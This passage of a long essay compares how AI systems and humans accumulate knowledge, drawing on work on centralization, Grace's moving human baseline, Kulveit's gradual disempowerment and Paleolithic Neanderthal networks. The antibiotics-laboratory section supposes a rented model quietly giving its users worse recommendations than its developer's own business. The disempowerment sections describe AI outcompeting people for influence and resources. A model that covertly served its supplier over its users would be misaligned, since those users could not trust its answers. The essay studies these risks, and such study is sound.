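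Patel is among those who stress that current systems are far from this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he called the lack of continual learning, or learning after release, a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it might be easier than it looks, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, from December 2025, Patel expected AI systems that can "copy and merge all their learnings" within a decade or two. Shared notes and Cursor's five-hour cycle are real progress since then and arrived faster than that timetable might suggest, but neither lets a central model take in everything its copies have learned.

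### From the shopkeeper to headquarters

AI can gather knowledge that used to be out of reach, even without perfect merging. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among people on the spot, and they cannot pass much of it on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data and letting headquarters process far more data. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a certain customer always wanted peppermint ice cream, but sales records now show it. Software can also learn an expert's unspoken habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns in the records that no person had noticed.

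Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the second change into a formula. Suppose headquarters deals with *N* similar local managers but can process information about only *K* of them. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

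$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

In a chain of 100 shops with α = 0.2, if headquarters can follow only ten shops, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable for central ownership to do better under the formula. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. This holds only if the managers' knowledge can reach headquarters. When it can't, leaving the managers in charge always does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

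Companies were moving decisions to headquarters before today's AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 percent. Companies have grown larger for many reasons, so these figures are weak evidence about AI, but the two chains show that headquarters can take over local managers' decisions once it can get the data.

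Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognize several limits. Machines can fail in rare situations that left few records, and people are still better at some work that depends on touch or on reading a face. Laws may require a human decision. A rover on Mars has to operate on its own because a signal takes minutes to arrive. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. They also warn that people who no longer make decisions have less reason to acquire the knowledge needed to make them. The gap would then widen because employees would learn less while headquarters learned more.

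Centralization could also make it less useful to hire a competitor's staff, if more of a company's skill is in its model weights and so doesn't leave with employees. Patel notes that General Motors can hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it likes but cannot legally get Tesla's self-driving model or the records of the driving that trained it. Patel also worries that a company's own shareholders would be at a disadvantage, because they would know roughly what they know now, "i.e. roughly nothing", while the AI managers knew everything.

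### What the internet has not fixed

The internet made it almost free to store a text and send it anywhere, but it did much less to help the people sending and receiving it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles only about 60 bits a second, and they note that each transfer of knowledge from one person to another uses an organization's resources. The internet may even have increased the number of these transfers. As the stock of knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, so people specialize more and depend more on reports from other specialists.

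AI also faces the problem of reporting. The models that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig surveyed in 2025 could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once. Patel puts Google at about 200,000 employees. If each wrote one page a day, the central model would need to read about a hundred times its limit every day. A hundred copies could read everything, but they would then have to summarize it for the central model, much as Google's managers do for Pichai. The central model could also search the originals, which helps when it knows what to look for. Retraining could put far more into its weights, but Cursor's experience suggests this would involve losses and delays.

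AI has a clearer advantage in retaining knowledge despite turnover. People retire, resign and die, and an online archive preserves only what they wrote down, whereas a company can keep a model's weights indefinitely. But developers replace their models, often within months, and what the old model's copies learned on the job survives only in notes or training data. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues suggests that notes can survive the change, though with some loss.

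The largest difference is in training time. A medical student can now watch the world's best lectures for free, yet becoming a surgeon still takes more than a decade. Patel suspects that top achievers in many fields are getting older because it takes longer to learn everything that earlier generations discovered. Training a leading AI model takes months and costs a great deal of money, but the developer only has to do it once, and every copy starts work fully trained. This advantage does not depend on merging, on Hinton's trillion bits or on any future invention. People have no comparable way to skip training, although they can use the trained copies.

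## The view that people and AI form one culture

Anyone who uses a trained copy of a model shares in what it has learned. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a rare drug interaction gets an answer that other doctors worked out and published, and whatever this doctor publishes next may help train a later model. Several researchers conclude that people and AI belong to a single culture, rather than to two networks competing to learn faster. If they are right, the comparison with the Neanderthals fails, because AI learned to think from human writing and works for people, and *Homo sapiens* had no such relationship with Neanderthals.

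### What a model is made of

Farrell and colleagues group large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use knowledge scattered among strangers. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and buyers on the other side of the world use less of it, even if they haven't heard about the flood. The price leaves out almost everything about the mine, but it gives buyers enough information to act on. A model similarly compresses text and loses detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers the developer paid to rate the model's answers.

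*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes using a language model as a social relationship between the user and the people who wrote the training text. Researchers with access to both the model and its training data can trace some of its output to particular documents. The user normally doesn't see these sources, just as a shopper doesn't see the miners who dug up the raw materials for a product.

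People can belong to one culture and still have opposed interests, as landlords and tenants do. Writers and distributors need each other, but each side gains when the other's services are cheap. Markets and bureaucracies have often harmed the people at the bottom of them, and Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to affect who holds power too. The few companies that own the largest models are well placed to keep most of the benefit.

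This account's claim that models are not agents has become harder to defend. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models were no more agents than a library catalogue, and that making them bigger would not change this, though they allowed that some future AI system might be different. Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. Meanwhile, developers have trained models to plan and carry out long tasks. People can dispute whether such a system has motives of its own, but unlike a library catalogue, it acts on the world.

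Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept that AI systems are agents but still regard people and AI as one culture. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life and owed little to better brains. With language, culture began to accumulate. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They see AI as the next step in this history because a model's weights hold a compressed record of people communicating with one another. They expect mixed teams of people and AI, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many others in the afternoon.

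Evans and colleagues also find a kind of society inside a single model. With other researchers, they studied two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the text resembled a debate in which different points of view questioned and corrected one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made it debate more. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the debating, and concluded from the results that it gave the models their advantage on hard problems. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning is social. But it doesn't show that the society needs people in it, since a model that can criticize its own reasoning may have less need for human critics.

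Their forecast raises the same doubt. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually with trillions. At one trillion, there would be 125 agents for every person. The term "joint culture" describes who takes part, but not who decides anything. The view also has less independent support than the number of papers suggests, because James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 article and the newer paper, and the newer paper's three authors all list an affiliation with Google, which sells AI agents.

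### How machines enter a culture

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, gives a more detailed account of the mixing. Henrich is a co-author, so its framework draws on the same research as the collective brain. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. Machines now help create ideas and techniques, pass them on and select which spread. For example, an image generator can combine an avocado with an armchair. A chatbot passes on what it learned from books, much as a teacher would, though it does this badly for languages with little written material. A recommendation system chooses which songs or arguments millions of people come across, and people in turn choose which models to keep using.

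Proponents of this view find their best evidence that discoveries can pass from machines to people in the board game Go. Professional players' moves barely improved between 1950 and 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Their moves then improved suddenly, and some of the new ones were unlike both earlier human play and AlphaGo's own.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, does not fit the idea of a common inheritance. It started with the rules and no human games, and surpassed its human creators after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. People could still learn from such programs because they could study the games. Open access therefore kept Go a single culture, and shared ancestry had little to do with it. If the developer had kept the games private, there would have been two Go cultures, one much stronger than the other.

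### A baseline that moves

People's access to AI also raises the "human level" that AI is compared with. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace gives the example of art. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had an image generator. If people always have the latest AI as a tool, independent AI agents may never get far ahead of them on important tasks. Grace argues that a smaller gap would make people lose control more slowly and give them more time to respond, for example by subsidizing human involvement, though she does not claim that people would win.

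Grace grants the agent three advantages over a person with a tool. First, an ability may have no equivalent tool, if every way of training it also produces an agent. Second, an agent can fit each small choice in a job to the final goal, whereas a tool handles one part without any record of what the whole is for. Third, using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will compare prices throughout a supermarket, while other shoppers rarely bother to get out a calculator. She expects this last advantage to matter mainly for quick, minor tasks, since people will get out a calculator for something as important as a mortgage.

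Since she wrote, the tools have become agents. This weakens the second advantage, because a person can now give the tool the whole goal, but it also changes what the person contributes. When the agent plans and does the work, the person mostly chooses the goal, supplies facts the agent lacks and checks the result.

A faster AI agent does not shorten the time a person needs to check its work. Suppose an agent takes ten hours to design a pump and an engineer takes two hours to check the design. Together they need 12 hours, so the agent alone is 1.2 times as fast as the pair. If the next model finishes the design in one hour and the check still takes two, the pair needs three hours. The human baseline has improved, since the pair is four times as fast as before, but the agent alone is now three times as fast as the pair. The engineer could use another AI to speed up the check, but would then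 have to trust that AI.

Grace also thinks that distrust will hold agents back. People do not understand AI systems well enough to predict their behavior, so where trust matters, employers may prefer people with simpler tools even if an agent would do the job as well. A failed pump can cost far more than two hours of an engineer's time. Where mistakes are expensive, an engineer with simpler tools may therefore be more competitive than an agent despite being slower, at least until someone finds a cheaper way to show that the agent is reliable.

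### How widely people already use AI

The baseline has already moved a long way. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. By the end of July, its developer, OpenAI, said its models reached more than a billion active users and two million businesses. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, about 15 percent of the world's population. These counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on AI, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who directs agents all day.

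Published papers can give a better idea of how much one profession uses AI. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new paper in two fields during one week in September for an AI statement, to learn how many mathematicians use AI and how they disclose it. De Bie also set out to contact authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly. This count misses anyone who uses AI without saying so, and even an honest statement can mean anything from polishing the English to finding the proof.

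In September, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities instead of just answering questions as a chatbot does. A company could leave such agents in charge of its accounts or software, and its staff would then see only part of the work.

Evans and colleagues could describe such a company as a centaur, with people directing many agents, while Patel could describe it as partway to full automation. Which description fits better depends on whether the people there can still follow the work, redirect it and stop it, and the number of people who use AI does not measure this.

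### Whose side the tools are on

Grace's comparison counts people's AI tools as part of their abilities. But if those tools are copies of the same models that might compete with people, the same abilities count on both sides. AI tools raise the human baseline only while people have access to them and the tools do what their users want.

A hypothetical public laboratory searches for new antibiotics. By themselves, its ten analysts can assess 50 compounds a month. With a model rented from its developer, they assess 500. The developer's own copies of the model, working without people, assess 600, or 1.2 times as many. The laboratory now needs fewer analysts, so it lets two go. Then the developer starts a drug business and keeps the model for itself. Without it, the eight remaining analysts can assess 40 compounds a month. The developer's copies are now 15 times as fast as the laboratory, although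 the AI has not improved.

The laboratory still has every result it wrote down, so most of its stock of knowledge survives. It now works more slowly and has lost access to whatever was only in the model's weights. The analogy with print does not cover this loss, because a library keeps the books it has bought when their publisher closes, while a subscriber to a model keeps only the answers it saved. The laboratory would be better off if it had also kept an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to run. If the analysts could assess 300 compounds a month with this model, the developer's copies would be only twice as fast. The laboratory would still need chips and someone who knew how to run the model.

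A tool can count as part of what people can do even if they depend on someone else to supply it. The laboratory also relies on an electricity company, and descriptions of what modern people can do still include what they do with electricity. But the electricity company does not compete with the laboratory to find antibiotics, and it usually has a legal duty to keep supplying its customers. Competition among AI developers gives the laboratory some protection, since another developer would probably supply it if the first one stopped. That protection fails if every developer earns more by using its best models privately than by renting them out, or if a government restricts them all.

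It would be harder to notice a model that stayed available but stopped serving its users. If the developer's drug business got slightly better recommendations than the laboratory did, it would look to the analysts like a run of bad luck. They might catch the problem by testing some of the compounds the model rejected, or by asking a model from another company. AI tools therefore count as part of the human baseline to the extent that people can check what the tools do and could keep using them against the supplier's wishes. A model on the laboratory's own chips comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a rented one, and most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users use a model they could not run themselves.

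### Drift without a takeover

People could lose influence even if nobody withdrew anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures now broadly produce what people want. People bring this about deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot work without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labour has been about 60 percent of it for over a century. Companies make what people will pay for, and people can pay because companies need their work. Governments have provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and even dictators need people to staff the police.

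If AI does the work, this unplanned influence fades even if no one tries to weaken it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and the public. For a time people might be richer than ever while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, since the designers' companies would be under the same pressure.

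*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, notes that companies, universities and states compete, and that cultural evolution favours the ways of working that succeed. It suggests that people could steer the competition among organizations that combine people with AI, and so protect human survival and control. But if the organizations with the fewest people do best, competition will gradually remove people from these hybrid organizations. A hybrid culture would then be a step towards one that AI systems run by themselves.

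*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) makes a similar argument about ideas. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The prophecy has no followers today because it ruined the community that believed it. Until now every idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on, so an idea that lasted could do only limited harm to its believers. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems could last even if they did great harm to people, just as a virus that lives mainly in one species can survive even if it is deadly to another.

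The examples so far are mostly comic. In May 2024 Google's AI advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which other AI systems then cited when they recommended an eighth of a cup. Kulveit and colleagues also describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Developers usually adjust their products to prevent this, so in this case people still control what spreads.

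A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that most of the world's ideas spread without any help from the Xhosa, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. This is a good objection, because ideas that can spread without a group of people do not necessarily spread better by harming them. Kulveit makes a more modest and believable prediction, that the most successful ideas may be those that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them through AI. One candidate is the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and should have its wealth.

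### What institutions could do about it

Another reader doubted that people would be ruined while their institutions survived. The reader argued that police would disable a robot that tried to kill someone, that people whose work had become worthless could live on dividends or welfare, and that a government that abandoned them would lose the next election. Somebody might overthrow the government or cancel the election, but that would be a familiar kind of takeover. Kulveit's essay, however, argues that elections do not help people whose wishes have themselves gone wrong: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle." Democracies can usually reverse their terrible choices later, but a voter who has given everything away to an AI may not be able to reverse that choice.

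Evans and colleagues want new institutions alongside the existing ones. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they think it cannot work for billions of agents. A court relies on defined roles for the judge, lawyers and jury, and it can function whoever fills them. AI agents could have such roles too, and some could check others. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review risk assessments from another branch of government. Without AI of their own, regulators would have to monitor automated trading systems with spreadsheets.

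These checks are only as independent as the models behind them. If the company and the labour department rent the same model, both may miss a bias in its weights. The department would also depend on the developer for the model it inspects with, much as the laboratory depended on one for its analyses. To carry out this plan properly, a government would need models from several developers, preferably including some it could run itself.

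Farrell and colleagues note that peer review and libel law tempered the effects of print, and that deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission did the same for American finance. People had to bring about each of these changes. Congress created the last two in 1933 and 1934, after a stock market crash and thousands of bank failures. Voters suffered the damage first, but they could demand a remedy from a government that needed their work and their taxes. This history is encouraging only up to a point, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which governments would need neither people's work nor their taxes.

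Pensioners do little paid work and governments still spend heavily on them, which is somewhat reassuring. But they have the support of younger people, who pay taxes and expect to grow old. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that requires few workers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the money for the public. Several monarchies that grew rich on oil have given their people comfortable lives but very little say in government. If AI profits work like oil revenue, people have a fair chance of keeping the strong institutions they already have, but will find new ones much harder to win.

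## Human networks in the Paleolithic and today

The comparison between AI and early *Homo sapiens* rests partly on the claim that the *Homo sapiens* who arrived in Europe had much wider networks than the Neanderthals they replaced. People who expect AI's lead over humanity to be far smaller than that lead also rely on this claim, because if the Paleolithic lead was small, their view implies that AI and humanity would be nearly equal. Studies from 2026 have reached conflicting conclusions about how large the Paleolithic lead was, and much of the best evidence for wide human networks dates from long after the Neanderthals had disappeared.

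### Inferring networks from habitat

Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, give the strongest recent support for a real difference. They studied Europe between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago, when the climate swung between colder and warmer phases. Nobody can count the people who lived then, so they adapted a method that ecologists use for animals. They used the locations of known Neanderthal and early *Homo sapiens* sites to work out what land and climate each group favoured, then mapped the parts of Europe that would have suited each group. They then looked for "core" regions, large and productive enough to support a stable population, and reconstructed the networks that could have joined them.

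The method needs an estimate of how far people travelled, which the researchers took from records of more recent hunter-gatherers. Ariane Burke, who led the work, told St-Cyr-Leroux (2026, *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?*) that a local group of 25 to 50 people typically used about 2,500 square kilometres in a year, roughly the area of Luxembourg.

The regions that suited *Homo sapiens* were better connected than those that suited Neanderthals. Neanderthal regions were also linked, but the links were weaker in central and eastern Europe, and long distances separated the western Neanderthals from those in the southeast. The links were stronger in Iberia, which may have helped Neanderthals there survive longer. Burke and colleagues also found that good habitat remained for both groups through every change of climate, so they doubt that climate alone caused the Neanderthals' extinction.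 The two groups' regions overlapped by at most 5 percent at any one time, according to ScienceAlert.

All of these links are inferred from habitat, so two suitable regions that lay close together count as connected even if nobody walked between them. The travel settings also come from *Homo sapiens*, so the reconstructed network would be wrong for Neanderthals if they travelled shorter or longer distances than recent hunter-gatherers. The result is therefore good evidence that geography gave the newcomers better opportunities for contact, but weaker evidence that they had more contact.

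It is also unclear what passed along the links. Burke describes them as a "safety net" through which groups could learn where the animals had gone, form partnerships, and use a neighbour's territory in a crisis. When the reindeer failed to appear, a band needed somewhere to go more than it needed better weapons. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, a 2025 preprint, is consistent with this account. In its simulation of the two species in a changing Europe, links between bands were the main influence on whether populations stayed stable. The simulated arrival of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely even when the newcomers had no built-in advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that small numbers alone might have been enough to cause the extinction.

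This weakens the comparison with AI. A better-connected population can outlast another because its members help one another survive, even if they don't learn any faster. The comparison supports writers who expect AI to out-learn people only if the newcomers' networks helped them learn, and the habitat study gives at least as much support to the idea that the networks helped them through hardship.

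### What DNA shows about Neanderthal contacts

DNA suggests that some Neanderthals had plenty of contact. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) recovered genetic material from 27 Neanderthal remains that were found in Belgium and France and are less than about 52,500 years old. The remains belonged to at least 11 people, according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026). One of them, from Goyet cave in Belgium, yielded only the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome.

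Such a genome contains evidence of how closely related the parents were. Everyone inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent. If the parents were cousins, long stretches of the two copies will be identical, because both came from the same ancestor a few generations earlier. When people can find partners only within one small group, their descendants carry many of these stretches.

Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains of Siberia fit this description. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* covers 11 individuals from Chagyrskaya Cave, including a father and his daughter. Long identical stretches made up as much as a third of their genomes. The Goyet individual, by contrast, had no excess of the longest stretches, which are the sign of recent inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no close relatives among the individuals they could compare, and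 little genetic difference between the Belgian sites. They conclude that Neanderthal groups in northwestern Europe had "substantial connectivity".

Even the Altai community was not completely closed. DNA that passes from mother to child varied about ten times as much there as DNA that passes from father to son, as one would expect if women moved in from other communities. Such women could have brought what they knew about hides or medicinal plants.

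Bossoms Mesa and colleagues say the Belgian result could be a local anomaly, and an outside expert made much the same point to Science Media Centre Spain. Bossoms Mesa's team also thinks contact probably happened in phases, when the climate made the region accessible, rather than continuously. The Goyet individual's genome was still much less diverse than those of people today. The site is also unusual, because the Neanderthals found there were butchered and apparently eaten, and chemical traces in their bones suggest they were not local.

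A more basic problem with using genes to measure the spread of knowledge is that about one migrant per generation can be enough to stop two populations from drifting far apart genetically. That is very little contact compared with trading and talking every season, though even one visit can matter a great deal to a craft. A single party of immigrants, for example, taught the Inughuit to build kayaks again. Groups can also exchange partners while keeping their own customs. The Neanderthals at Goyet and nearby Spy were genetically close, but the bones at Spy look more like deliberate burials than those at Goyet. Some archaeologists dispute this interpretation.

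### The man from Mandrin Cave

The best-known evidence of isolation comes from a Neanderthal nicknamed Thorin, who lived about 50,000 years ago and was found in Mandrin Cave, in the Rhône valley. Just over 100,000 years ago, his ancestors separated from those of a Neanderthal found at Vindija, in Croatia. The title of the 2024 paper that published Thorin's genome includes the phrase "long genetic and social isolation", and many newspapers reported that his people had spent 50,000 years without mixing with their neighbours.

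The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, thinks this is a mistake, because the two lineages need not have lived near each other for most of that time. If the ancestors of the Vindija Neanderthals came from further east and spread into Europe late, they could have been only distantly related to Thorin's people when they arrived near them. Thorin's parents were related, but not remarkably closely. His genome had about 100 million DNA letters in long identical stretches, compared with more than 300 million in an earlier Neanderthal from the Altai, and Hawks compares the pattern to that of traditional societies in which cousins often marry.

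Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have since strengthened this argument with a tooth from Couvin, in Belgium. It came from a Neanderthal of the same deep maternal lineage as Thorin, so the lineage was not confined to one valley in the south of France. The dates still conflict, because genetic methods make both individuals look much older than the layers in which archaeologists found them.

Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, show how unusual Thorin's lineage was. They compared 22 late Neanderthals using DNA inherited from the mother, and 20, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to a single branch. That branch began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably among Neanderthals who survived a cold period in southwestern France and whose descendants later spread across Europe.

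This suggests that Neanderthals moved over long distances, but descendants of the same migrants do not necessarily stay in touch. Fotiadou and colleagues note that these genetically similar Neanderthals made very different kinds of tools. They also estimate that the Neanderthal population shrank quickly from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. Even if earlier groups had kept in touch, the last Neanderthals had fewer people to learn from.

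### How far stone and shells travelled

Objects are more direct evidence of contact, because somebody had to carry them. In *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe*, Sánchez de la Torre, Mangado and colleagues (2026) examined 1,041 pieces of worked stone from Peña Capón, a rock shelter in central Spain. They compared the pieces' texture and chemistry with rock samples and traced five to outcrops in France, 600 to 700 kilometres away. This is the longest confirmed journey for worked stone in Paleolithic Europe. The region around the shelter had plenty of usable stone, so the researchers suggest that people valued the French pieces as gifts that maintained distant friendships. The contacts lasted for about 1,400 years.

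Shells travelled even further. *Mobility and social identity in the Mid Upper Paleolithic* (Nițu, Cârciumaru and colleagues, 2019) describes pierced shells of a Mediterranean species at Poiana Cireșului in Romania, more than 900 kilometres from the nearest source. *The microstructure and the origin of the Venus from Willendorf* notes that other Mediterranean shells reached Sprendlingen, near the Rhine, over 600 kilometres from the sea.

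But Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, long before the date of any of these finds. The Romanian shells are about 30,000 years old, and the layers at Peña Capón are between roughly 26,000 and 22,000 years old. People who cite such finds as evidence of the newcomers' advantage are comparing Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* who lived hundreds of generations later.

The people who met the Neanderthals left fewer signs of distant contact. Many early *Homo sapiens* in Europe belonged to a culture called the Aurignacian. According to *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian*, most of their stone came from the area where they used it, although pieces often moved between areas in western Europe and along the middle Danube. *Multivariate analyses of Aurignacian and Gravettian personal ornaments support cultural continuity* (2025) reports that people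 of the next culture, the Gravettian, shared bead styles over larger regions than Aurignacian people did. This suggests that networks grew after the Neanderthals had gone.

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) avoided the mismatch by comparing Neanderthals only with *Homo sapiens* who lived at the same time, mostly in Africa. They examined 11 proposed explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, including the idea that modern humans had larger social networks, and found no adequate archaeological support for any of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved stone. *Prehistoric Perspectives on “Others” and “Strangers”* reports that in the Levant, where both groups lived, both sometimes used stone from relatively distant sources.

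However, stone is weak evidence of social ties. A piece found 200 kilometres from its source might have passed between ten people, or one person might have carried it the whole way. A well-connected group might also have had no reason to import stone. *Identity and mobility through personal ornaments in Upper Paleolithic cantabrian hunter-gatherer societies* reports that at Llonín Cave in northern Spain, over 90 percent of the stone in one set of layers, dating from long after the Neanderthals, came from within 5 kilometres. The same cave has ornaments and art that link it to places much further away. If Neanderthals exchanged mostly hides, food and stories, archaeologists would find very little evidence of it.

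It is even harder to tell whether the two groups learned from each other. They certainly met, since all 13 genomes recovered from *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia before 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations or so. Nobody has found recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in any of the 16 late Neanderthals with suitable data. One possible reason is that children of mixed couples grew up with *Homo sapiens*. If so, knowledge might also have passed mostly from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*.

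At the cave of Arcy-sur-Cure in France, archaeologists found ornaments and fine bone tools in layers that also contained Neanderthal remains, a hint that Neanderthals learned as well. Villa and Roebroeks accept dates that suggest Neanderthals made these objects, but the dates do not show whether the Neanderthals had the idea themselves or copied the newcomers. Some archaeologists think the ornaments slipped down from a later layer.

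The evidence fits a modest difference in how connected Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were when they met, followed by a large expansion of human networks. A wide difference remains possible, particularly in southeastern Europe, where the habitat study found weak Neanderthal links and nobody has DNA evidence comparable to the Belgian results. The evidence does not support the idea that isolated Neanderthal families faced a continent-wide *Homo sapiens* network.

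### What "far smaller" would mean

Henrich's model of skill makes it possible to see how much the size of the Paleolithic gap matters. If two groups find a craft equally hard (the same α) and their results vary equally (the same β), everything cancels except the numbers of learners, and the larger group's advantage in each generation is

$$\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 = \beta \ln\frac{N_1}{N_2}$$

If each newcomer belonged to a network twice the size of a Neanderthal's, the newcomers' advantage would be β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. If "far smaller" means at most a tenth as large, an AI collective's advantage over humanity could be no more than 0.069β. A collective with 8 percent more learners than humanity would exceed that limit. If the newcomers' networks had been ten times as large as the Neanderthals', the collective could still have only about 26 percent more learners than humanity.

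These figures are not forecasts, partly because near-identical copies do not count as separate learners the way people do. But they show a weakness in the objection, because the advantage depends on the ratio between the sizes of the two networks, not on the size of either one. Eight billion people are far more than a few thousand Neanderthals, but that does not limit the ratio if the AI network can grow too.

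A stronger defense of the human baseline would rest on what has changed in kind rather than on size. Modern civilization has records that outlast the people who made them, and its members can study their rival's work, which Neanderthals could do only when they met a stranger or found an abandoned camp. The two Paleolithic groups also lived mostly apart, with only 5 percent overlap in the habitat study, whereas AI systems operate in the same offices as people and draw on the same internet. People therefore have far more chance to learn from AI, but they also have nowhere to live away from it.

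### The network people have now

*Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* puts the average population of western and central Europe during the Aurignacian at about 1,500, with a range of 800 to 3,300. By Burke's figures, that would be 30 to 60 local groups. The United Nations estimates that the world now has about 8.3 billion people.

Most people alive today can read. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, counted 739 million people aged 15 or over who lacked basic literacy in 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people, about three quarters of the population, used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not. The network still leaves out many people who know things about soils, illnesses and local politics that few others have written down.

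Far fewer people discover new things for a living. UNESCO's 2021 science report counts the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, and there are surely more today. The US National Science Foundation counted 3.3 million science and engineering articles published in 2022. Neither figure includes most of what mechanics, nurses and farmers learn at work, although many of them now share it in videos and online forums.

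As a group, researchers could easily read everything they publish. Suppose each of the 8.9 million researchers reads for an hour every working day at 240 words a minute, and each article is 5,000 words long. Each researcher would then read 720 articles a year, and together they could read every new article more than 1,900 times.

Combining what is in those articles is much harder. Research on the collective brain suggests that many inventions are combinations. The 3.3 million articles form about 5.4 trillion pairs, and a researcher who reads 720 articles has seen about 259,000 of them. Even if no two researchers read the same pair, together they would cover only about 42 percent of all pairs. The real share must be far lower, since colleagues in one field read many of the same articles and almost none from most other fields.

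In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical articles that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, had unusually thick blood. Nobody had published the suggestion that fish oil might help these people, though all the necessary facts were in articles that anyone could read in a library. A small clinical trial later found that fish oil did help some patients.

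### What slows knowledge down

Most readers also need years of training before an article is useful to them. Billions of people can read an article on plasma physics for free but could not understand it. The effective audience for most new knowledge is therefore closer in size to a village than to a civilization, and adding internet users does little to enlarge it.

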